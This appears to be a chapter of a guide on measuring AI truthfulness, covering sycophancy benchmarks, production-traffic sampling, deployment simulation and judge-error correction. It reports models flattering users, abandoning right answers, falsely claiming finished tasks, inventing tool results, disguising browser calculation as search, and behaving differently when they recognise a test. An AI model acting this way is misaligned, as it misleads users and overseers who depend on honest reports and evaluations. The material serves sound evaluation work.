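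The position of a formatting instruction also had an effect. SycEval's objections end with a request for a concise reply. When Gupta and colleagues moved this request into the original question, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave up right answers fell from 54.7% to 42.8%. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B's overall rate of caving. The researchers tested no leading models, so the size of these effects in a current assistant is unknown. A team should still decide whether its objections name an answer, write them, and then keep them unchanged.

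Gupta and colleagues also sampled 20 replies to each prompt. If a model capitulates one time in five, its most likely reply will usually not be a capitulation, so a test that uses only that reply could report a capitulation rate of zero.

### Advice, and disputes told from both sides

Requests for personal advice often contain no claim that a judge could check against a reference answer. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for these conversations. It defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to present. Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested 11 models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and seven open-weight models.

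One part of the benchmark compares the models' answers with crowdsourced human answers to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. A GPT-4o judge labels every answer for three behaviours. For each behaviour, its labels matched the majority label of three human annotators in at least 83% of cases.

| Behaviour | Models, average | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
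| Avoids clear guidance | 84% | 21% | 63 points |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

The models differ from people most in avoiding clear guidance. People also usually accept the user's framing, so the models' acceptance of it would look like their worst result only if the human figures were left out.

A model that validates users more than strangers online do isn't necessarily at fault, and Cheng and colleagues don't specify how an ideal model should behave. They therefore added 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The consensus among readers was that each of these posters was at fault. The models still scored 46 points above the human commenters on average. This is stronger evidence of sycophancy, because reassurance is harder to justify when the user has treated someone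 badly.

The human baseline also guards against overcorrection. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating or less indirect, the models dropped supportive language even where it was appropriate, and their scores fell below the human level. A sensible target for such a row is therefore a range around the human rate rather than zero.

Another part of the benchmark measures sycophancy without deciding who is right. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote each one from the other party's point of view. The tested model reads the two versions in separate conversations and gives only a verdict on each. If it clears both narrators, it has sided with whoever was speaking. Models did this in 48% of pairs on average. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68%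 for Llama-3-8B.

The method depends on accurate rewrites. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, audited the rewritten posts and found that 52% had lost important details. If a rewrite omits the insult that put the second narrator in the wrong, "not at fault" may be a fair answer to the rewritten post. Using only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured sycophancy rate by 13 points, though it remained substantial.

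Wang's audit was a five-week course project, but its rate for DeepSeek-V3, 66%, is almost the same as the 65% that Cheng and colleagues reported, so it seems to have reproduced the original test properly. A company that writes its own paired stories should have a person read every pair before the first month. This only needs to be done once if the stories stay fixed.

Another weakness of the score is that it counts only the pairs in which the model clears both narrators, so a model that blamed everybody would get a perfect zero. The team should also record how often the model blames both, since a fall in the score could simply mean that the model has become harsher.

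The same two-sided design works for opinions. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, had a simulated user discuss 38 topics with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. In separate five-turn conversations, the user supported a claim, opposed it or was undecided. The researchers counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if its final stance followed the user's. The median sycophancy rate was 50% when the user asked for the assistant's opinion and 79% when the user argued a case without asking. A test with only direct questions would have missed much of this behaviour.

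### Gemini at both ends of the ranking

SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic of the three models it tests, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least sycophantic of eleven. Ye and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in what the benchmarks measure. Both rankings can be right, because a model's readiness to change an algebra answer is weak evidence of whether it will tell someone that they treated their sister unfairly.

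Two further differences probably contribute. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model in SycEval because of its switches from wrong answers to right ones, which most people would not call sycophantic. SycEval also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, while ELEPHANT tested the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Gemini's position also varied within ELEPHANT. It had or shared the best score on seven of the eleven measures. But on ordinary requests for advice, it validated users 52 points more often than people did, slightly above the 50-point average for all the models. A company buying an assistant to give advice would learn little from the overall ranking.

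*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because it uses the same models throughout. It reports three tests on successive training versions of three small open models. The table shows the results for one of them, Tülu 3, after an early round of fine-tuning on example answers and at the end of training.

| Test | After early fine-tuning | Final version |
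|---|---|---|
| Gives up right answers under pushback (SycEval) | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| Sides with opinions the user has stated | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 74.5% | 74.0% |

A team that tracked only one of these would have reported an improvement, a decline or almost no change, depending on which one it chose. The average of all three rises by one point, which hides the two larger changes.

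The tests' results do overlap somewhat, as another of the models, OLMo 3, had the highest or joint-highest score on all three. But the overlap can be small. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of *Syco-bench*, an earlier set of four tests. A good result on one kind of sycophancy is therefore weak evidence about the others.

### Right and wrong corrections side by side

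A model that never changes an answer has a capitulation rate of zero, so a test also has to include users who are right. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) is such a test, with 600 multiple-choice questions in eight domains and at three difficulty levels. The user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a specific wrong answer, and each kind of pressure comes in three fixed wordings. The benchmark also measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept right suggestions while resisting wrong ones. Resistance to pressure and selectivity both varied substantially across seven widely used assistants. Sinha concludes that willingness to change an answer does not by itself make a model selective.

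A hypothetical example shows why the second measurement is needed. Each month, a company takes 200 questions that its assistant answered correctly and has a simulated user propose a wrong answer to each. It also takes 200 questions that the assistant got wrong and has the simulated user propose the right answer.

| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong corrections accepted (of 200) | 60 (30%) | 30 (15%) |
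| Right corrections accepted (of 200) | 150 (75%) | 90 (45%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 45 points | 30 points |
| All corrections accepted (of 400) | 210 (52.5%) | 120 (30%) |
| Right answers at the end (of 400) | 290 | 260 |

The assistant now resists corrections more often, but it is no better at telling valid ones from invalid ones. Its capitulation rate has halved, but it rejects more than half of the valid corrections and ends the conversations with 30 fewer right answers. A scorecard with only the capitulation rate would show a clear success, and a pooled rate like SycEval's would also show a large improvement.

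Let *C* be the capitulation rate and *U* the share of right corrections that the assistant accepts. The gap, *U* − *C*, is zero for an assistant that ignores whether the user is right, however often it gives way. The gap can also shrink just because both rates are approaching zero. The statistic *d*′ from signal detection theory accounts for this by converting each rate to a position on a normal curve before subtracting. In the example, *d*′ falls from 1.20 to 0.91, so the assistant has become worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones.

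Whether users are worse off depends on *w*, the share of their corrections that are wrong. The share of right answers at the end is *w*(1 − *C*) + (1 − *w*)*U*, which is the same for both months when *w* is two thirds. Above that, the assistant that changes its answers less often leaves more users with a right answer. It might suit a product whose users are usually wrong when they object, but it would serve experts checking its work poorly.

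In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models suggested answers to factual questions, half of them right and half wrong. When the suggestion came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. So although Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic on the first measure, much of its apparent resistance to users was a general reluctance to change an answer.

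Attempts to reduce sycophancy can also make models less responsive to reliable information. Shapira and colleagues found that system prompts warning models against deferring to the user also made them less willing to follow trustworthy sources. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of giving up right answers by 33 percentage points, but it also cut the model's rate of correcting wrong answers after seeing evidence by 49 to 54 points.

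This trade-off is common but not inevitable. On questions about obscure people and things, the same kind of training reduced the model's capitulation by 42 points and improved its use of evidence by about 10. A team can't assume either outcome, so it has to measure both rates after every attempted fix.

Testers need to word the right corrections carefully. Shapira and colleagues argue that testers should judge a model's change of answer by the support the user gave, because the model has no access to the answer key. A bare "I think it's Bruch" is weak evidence even when Bruch is the right answer. Ma and colleagues accordingly pair wrong corrections with mere insistence and right ones with a reference note. But a model could score well in that design by accepting anything that looks like a reference.

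For a monthly test, it is simplest to use identical wording for right and wrong corrections. The gap between how often the assistant accepts each kind then shows whether it rechecks its answer and can recognise the better one. A company whose users often paste in documents could add a smaller set of right corrections with evidence attached and report those results separately.

### Rows to report

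The scorecard for almost any assistant that answers factual questions needs two sycophancy rows, the capitulation rate and the share of valid corrections accepted. They should be next to each other, each with its own target. The gap between the two rates is a useful note but can't replace them, because assistants that behave very differently can have the same gap. Rates of 30% and 75% give a gap of 45 points, and so do rates of 5% and 50%.

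The scorecard for an assistant that gives personal advice should have a third row, the share of paired disputes in which the assistant tells both narrators they were not at fault. For an assistant that comments on users' writing or business plans, the third row should probably be its rate of unwarranted praise, compared with the rate for human reviewers. Pushback tests don't measure praise, so they could have missed much of what was wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI called "overly flattering or agreeable".

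These rows measure how the assistant responds to scripted users. Measuring how often real users push back or ask for reassurance requires a production sample.

The company should not combine the rows into one sycophancy score. Readers could not tell whether a combined score had improved because the assistant abandoned fewer right answers, accepted fewer corrections of any kind, or stopped praising bad work. Each would call for a different response.

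## Sampling real conversations as well as fixed test questions

In the running example, the assistant got 28% of November's test questions wrong. That doesn't mean it got 28% of customers' questions wrong, because test writers tend to choose hard questions. OpenAI built its mental health test from cases its models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. To find out how often users encounter failures, a company has to grade a production sample, which is a random sample of real conversations with the deployed model.

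A production sample can't replace the fixed test set, though. Users ask different things each month, so a higher error rate may come from a change in the questions rather than in the model. Few real questions come with a reference answer, which makes judging slower and less reliable. Serious but unusual cases, such as questions about a child who has swallowed medicine, may not appear in a month's sample, whereas a fixed test can include fifty of them. The production sample gives a better estimate of how many people a failure affects, but changes in the model are easier to detect with the fixed set.

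### Test scores and real traffic for GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy on both fixed test messages and real conversations. On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for its replacement, gpt-5-main. OpenAI also gave the new model to some users and graded a random sample of its replies. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

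The agreement suggests that the fixed test measured something users encountered. But OpenAI published only the relative declines in real traffic, which it called preliminary. A scorecard row needs the rates themselves, because a reader can't tell from a relative decline whether sycophancy fell from 10% of replies to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

To measure factual errors, OpenAI used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let the models search the web. A judge with web access checked the claims in each reply, and human reviewers agreed with the judge on 75% of claims. The results are in the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

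| Model | Incorrect claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main (replaced GPT-4o) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking (replaced o3) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers fell from 52% for GPT-4o to 47% for gpt-5-main, and from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking. A team that ran only this test would have expected a modest gain, but major errors on realistic prompts fell by 44% and 78%, respectively. Web access probably explains part of the difference, because OpenAI ran SimpleQA without it. gpt-5-main also made fewer correct claims per reply than GPT-4o, so shorter answers may account for some of its improvement.

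### Building a production row

Building a production row takes five steps. Some of the details below come from the procedure Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used to sample ChatGPT traffic in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. **Define the eligible traffic.** The team writes down which products, languages and groups of users count. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from users who let OpenAI improve its models with their data.
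2. **Sample at random.** The team draws turns (a user message and the reply to it) with equal probability from the whole month. Sampling turns gives long conversations more weight than sampling conversations does, so the row should state the unit.
3. **Remove identifying data.** Software strips out names, account links and similar details before any judge or person reads the text.
4. **Freeze the grading prompt.** The judge reads the conversation up to the sampled reply and labels only that reply, with the same instructions every month.
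5. **Report a rate.** Twelve failures in 40,000 turns is 30 per 100,000. For common failures, a percentage is easier to read. The row should also give the number of failures and the sample size.

Sampling from the whole month matters because rates can vary a lot from week to week. In the typical category that Williams and colleagues tracked, the rate varied more between weeks under one model than between successive models. They caution that OpenAI also updated system prompts during those weeks. Whatever the cause, a team that samples only the last week of each month could mistake this variation for an effect of a new model.

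Some rows use only a fraction of the sample. To measure capitulation in real traffic, the judge has to find the turns in which a user objects to an answer. If 2% of 50,000 sampled turns contain an objection, the capitulation rate is based on 1,000 turns, and fewer once the judge excludes cases where the user was right. The share of turns that contain an objection is also worth reporting.

### Conversations the sample leaves out

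Williams and colleagues excluded users who had opted out, temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, and traffic from developers' own products and the coding tool Codex. For technical reasons, they also excluded conversations with attached files. They state that their rates best represent the remaining traffic.

Excluding conversations with attached files would be a serious problem for a scorecard with a faithfulness row, because much of the document work happens in those conversations. Users who opt out or choose temporary chats may also ask about more sensitive matters than other users do. If the eligible 80% of traffic has a failure rate of 5% and the other 20% has a rate of 15%, the overall rate is 7%, but even a very large sample of the eligible traffic will give an estimate of about 5%.

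The company can't grade conversations it has promised not to read, but it can state what share of traffic the row covers and compare that share from month to month. It can also use fixed tests to approximate some of the conversations it can't read, for instance by writing documents that resemble the files customers attach.

### When the mix of questions changes

Suppose an assistant fails on 20% of medical questions and 5% of all others. In the first month, 10% of questions are medical. That share rises to 20% in the second month, after a health insurer starts recommending the product.

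| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Medical share of traffic | 10% | 20% |
| Failure rate, medical | 20% | 20% |
| Failure rate, other | 5% | 5% |
| Overall failure rate | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Failure rate at fixed weights | 6.5% | 6.5% |

The overall rate in month two is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. It rose by nearly a quarter although the assistant is as good as before. To remove the effect of the mix, the team weights every later month's failure rates by month one's topic shares. The corrected rate is the sum of *w* × *r* over all topics, where *w* is a topic's fixed weight and *r* is its current failure rate. For month two, this is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%.

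The correction can even reverse the apparent direction of a change. If the medical failure rate had fallen to 18% in month two, the overall rate would still have risen, to 7.6%, but the corrected rate would have fallen to 6.3%. The team should report both figures. The uncorrected rate describes what users experienced, which can get worse even if the model hasn't changed, as when customers ask twice as many medical questions.

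Fixed weights correct only for shifts between the listed topics. If medical questions become harder, because patients start asking about drug interactions instead of opening hours, the medical failure rate will rise and the weights won't remove that rise. The judge or classifier that assigns the topics also has to stay the same. Small topics are also hard to measure precisely. If 10% of a 5,000-turn sample is medical questions, the margin is about 3.5 points on a failure rate of 20%, because there are only 500 of them. A team that cares about a small topic can sample a set number of turns from it every month, and the weights will correct the overall figure.

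### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Ordinary sampling of production conversations reveals a new model's faults only after users have encountered them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method by Williams and colleagues, called deployment simulation, for estimating how common those faults will be before the model is released. They take random conversations with the current model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Judges with frozen prompts then count the known kinds, and the resulting rates are the forecast. After the release, the same judges grade real conversations with the new model so the researchers can check the forecast.

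They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The judges tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The categories did not include ordinary factual mistakes or capitulation, so the study doesn't show how well the method would forecast most rows of a truthfulness scorecard.

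The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a fixed test set of real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all categories, the simulation was right for 84% of changes that large. Its advantage was smaller when the researchers also counted small changes in disallowed content. It was then right in 20 of 27 cases, compared with 16 for the challenging prompts.

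Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because some of these behaviours are hundreds of times as common as others, and any sensible forecast would predict those large differences. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

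The researchers also found no overall advantage over that assumption in their own test (*p* = 0.66). The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 but only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Williams and colleagues explain that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, and that their simulation has its own bias, which matters most when the rate changes little.

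The table shows the results for the five categories closest to truthfulness, per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true despite reasoning that it isn't | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presents uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claims to have completed a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
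| Misstates or invents results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for invented tool results was a clear success, since it predicted a threefold rise that no one would have expected from the previous rate. The worst failure, in the last row, was for the behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The simulation forecast a sharp fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

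Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, including a different sampling pipeline that they have since replaced. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences. They report that their audit would have discovered calculator hacking before it first reached users with GPT-5.1, though they ran that check afterwards and on only one behaviour.

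The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts is a further reason for caution. The team registered a first set before the release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered a second set in April. The model was already in use by then, though nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in both comparison forecasts, and both corrections made the simulation compare less favourably. The team published all three versions of the results, which makes the study more credible.

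For a monthly scorecard, the method may be more useful for comparing two models than for forecasting. A team can replay the same 5,000 conversations with October's model and November's. Because the users' messages are identical, a change in traffic, even within a topic, can't explain a difference between the models' results. But the team needs continued access to the older model, and the comparison covers only one reply per conversation. An assistant that uses tools is harder to replay because someone has to reconstruct the files and services it would have used.

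OpenAI now publishes some estimates of this kind. In the card for GPT-5.5, it reports results on "representative prompts" separately from those on challenging ones, as it did for GPT-5.4.

### Public conversations for outside testers

Researchers outside an AI company don't have its logs, but they could use WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models and compared the results with rates from real ChatGPT traffic.

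For the categories of misaligned behaviour, the estimates were off by an average factor of 3.6 when the judge could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't, which is the usual situation for an outsider. A factor of 3.6 means that a true rate of 100 might be estimated as 360 or 28. In the main study, which covered three of the five models, the factors were 2.5 and 3.1. WildChat is better for ranking models than for estimating rates. Its ranking of 15 models from four companies barely changed when the researchers replaced the judge.

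The estimates were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic work, in which a model uses tools over many steps. They report errors there about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. These six make up most of the eight categories behind the average of 3.6, so the figure of 37 must have been calculated differently. It is safer to conclude only that the errors were far larger.

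The six include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and invented tool results, so WildChat is weakest on the categories that matter most for truthfulness. The dataset's contents help explain this, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting. An outside tester could use WildChat to compare how two models handle everyday chat, but should not publish the results as estimates of real error rates.

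### How large a sample rare failures need

If a failure has a true rate *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random turns is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which reaches 95% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Sheahan and Carroll note that 100,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one case only if the true rate is about 3 in 100,000.

| True rate | Turns needed for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
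| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

A count of zero is therefore weak reassurance. If a company finds no cases in 100,000 turns, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 300 failures a month for a product with 10 million monthly turns.

Measuring how often a failure occurs takes far more data than finding one case of it. The margin of error, as a share of the rate, is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of cases. Ten cases give a margin of about 60%, and 100 cases give about 20%. To measure calculator hacking to within 20% at its rate of 35.2 per 100,000 turns, a team would need to grade about 280,000 turns. Most companies can't grade that many every month, so they should limit their production rows to failures that occur at least a few times per thousand turns and test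 for rarer ones with fixed questions.

False alarms can also outnumber real failures. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 adds 100 false cases per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate of calculator hacking. OpenAI's monitor for deceptive replies flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies in representative conversations. On a validation set, 81% of its flags were correct, but that share would be lower in traffic where deception was less common. For rare failures, a person should read every flagged reply, which is feasible because there are few of them.

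Teams can find more failures by grading the conversations where they are likely. OpenAI describes a method called LASER that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth grading. A targeted sample overstates the failure rate unless the team corrects for how it chose the conversations. If the team grades every conversation that a classifier marks as suspicious and one in 100 of the rest, each failure found in that second group has to count as 100.

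The same question can also get a safe answer thousands of times and a harmful one once. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* points out that such answers will occur when people send models billions of queries a day. It proposes estimating their probability with importance sampling, which generates harmful answers more often than normal and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

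### Models that recognise a test

Test results may mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured evaluation awareness, the ability to tell evaluation from real use, by showing 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asking which were which. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

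Telling a model that it is talking to real users doesn't do much to stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this in the system prompt still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%, apparently because the prompts were worded like tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could also separate test prompts from deployment prompts using only the internal activity of six open-weight models.

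Real prompts remove most of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests for a file with a particular name. The real conversations it misclassified came mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

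Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Imperfectly simulated tools may have been one clue that the tasks were a test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported still more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi.

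The earlier turns of a replayed conversation may also contain clues that it is a test, because another model wrote them. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model behind a conversation affected how test-like it seemed, even after they regenerated the last nine messages. An ordinary production sample avoids this problem because the model being tested wrote those replies to actual users.

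These studies show that models can recognise tests, but they don't show how much this changes a factual answer or a response to pushback. It probably distorts results more for the scripted objections of a sycophancy test than for short factual questions, because a model that suspects a test can easily stick to its answer but can't acquire knowledge it lacks. A team can reduce this risk by writing its scripts in the style of its own users, including their typos and missing context. If the capitulation rate is much lower in the test than in comparable real conversations, one possible reason is that the model recognised the test.

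### Why user ratings are not enough

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are easy to collect, but they are a poor substitute for a graded sample because they measure approval, which sycophantic replies tend to win. In one of the user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Conversations with both were about the same length, so a measure of engagement would not have revealed the difference either.

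People also choose sycophantic assistants when they have alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

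Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that users rated conversations favourably even when they could be disempowering. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A scorecard based on such ratings could improve while the assistant became more sycophantic. User ratings played a part in the GPT-4o incident of April 2025.

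Ratings are still useful for finding failures. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and checked whether the new model repeated them. It warns that error rates on such conversations are much higher than in ordinary use. A company can likewise add staff-confirmed complaints to a separate fixed test set, as long as it doesn't treat the number of complaints as an error rate.

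## Choosing the automated judge and noticing when it changes

The judge counted the 280 wrong answers in November's row, and judges make mistakes. A judge can make the assistant look better than it is by missing wrong answers, or worse by marking good answers as wrong. The company that supplies the judge can also update it without notice, which may change the trend even though the assistant hasn't changed.

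### From labels to a rate

On the fixed test set, the rate is the number of answers the judge labels as wrong divided by the number of questions. Some judges return a score instead of a label. The classifier behind Vectara's leaderboard, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara treats anything below 0.5 as a hallucination. A higher cut-off would catch more bad summaries but also flag more good ones, so the reported rate depends partly on the cut-off.

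Sensitivity and specificity describe how accurately a judge identifies wrong answers. Sensitivity is the share of truly wrong answers that the judge labels wrong. Specificity is the share of all other answers, including refusals, that it does not label wrong. Simple agreement with people is a poor substitute. If 5% of summaries contain an unsupported claim, a judge that passes every summary agrees with people 95% of the time but catches none of the unsupported claims.

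Youden's index, *J*, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking *J* before trusting any figure that depends on a judge.

### Checking the judge against people

To estimate these error rates, people label a sample of the answers that the judge has already labelled. They should not see the judge's label or which month an answer came from, because either could influence them. Two people can label each answer and a third can settle disagreements. The resulting labels are still imperfect. Some of the human labels in FaithBench, a set of summaries, are wrong, according to Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*.

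A random sample of 200 of November's answers would contain only about 55 wrong ones. To get more, a team can draw 100 answers from the 280 that the judge flagged and 100 from the other 720. It then has to weight the results, because each flagged answer in the sample represents 2.8 answers and each unflagged one represents 7.2. Suppose people find that 87 of the flagged answers and 4 of the unflagged ones are wrong. After weighting, the judge caught about 244 of 272 wrong answers, a sensitivity of 89%. The unweighted counts, 87 of 91, would overstate the sensitivity as 96%.

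The judge needs a separate check for each metric, because one that is good at comparing short replies with a reference may be poor at checking a summary against a document. Accuracy also varies within a metric. When Tamber and colleagues used GPT-4o with a single prompt to look for unsupported claims in four sets of summaries, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) ranged from 65.9% on FaithBench, which was designed to be hard, to 82.6% on RAGTruth. A company should therefore test its judge on its own documents.

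Teams often try several judges or prompts before choosing one. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Noisy but Valid* that combining several prompts gave a better judge of toxic comments than either of two single prompts. They advise choosing the judge on one labelled sample and estimating its errors on another. Otherwise the chosen judge's score may be partly due to luck, and its error rates will look too low.

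A team can also improve a judge by showing it labelled examples. Before assessing a summary, Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge is given other summaries of the same article with errors marked by people. With o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, this raised balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% for the best prompt without examples to 84.0%. The method needs human labels for every source document, so it is impractical for a production sample but suits a fixed test set, where the documents are the same every month.

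### Correcting the reported rate

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work back to the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose Judge A, the judge in the running example, has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. November's 28% then implies a true wrong-answer share of (0.28 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or about 27.1%. Judge B has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90.

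| Same 1,000 answers, about 271 truly wrong | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers labelled wrong | 244 | 257 |
| Other answers labelled wrong | 36 | 73 |
| Reported rate | 28.0% | 33.0% |
| Corrected rate | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Judge A's figure gives the row an amber flag, while Judge B's is above the 30% limit and gives it a red one. Switching judges can also look like a trend. Judge A reported 25% in October, or 23.5% after correction. Judge B would have reported 30% for the same answers, so switching judges would have changed the row's figure by 5 points, more than the 3-point rise on November's scorecard.

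Judge A's result is close to the truth only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel at this rate. The judge overstates true rates below one third and understates those above. The distortion is worst for rare failures. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 flags about 5% of responses even when the assistant never fails, so improving the assistant could never bring the row down to a 2% target.

### The uncertainty that the correction adds

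The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, its margin is

1.96 × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ ] / *J*

where *p* is the reported rate from *n* answers, *r* is the corrected rate, *s* is sensitivity and *c* is specificity. People have labelled *m*₁ answers as wrong and *m*₀ as not wrong. The first term under the root is ordinary sampling error, and the other two come from estimating the judge's errors. For November's 27.1%, the margin depends on the number of human labels as follows.

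| Human labels, half of them wrong answers | Margin |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.7 points |
| 200 | ±5.3 points |
| 500 | ±4.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.8 points |
| Judge's error rates known exactly | ±3.3 points |

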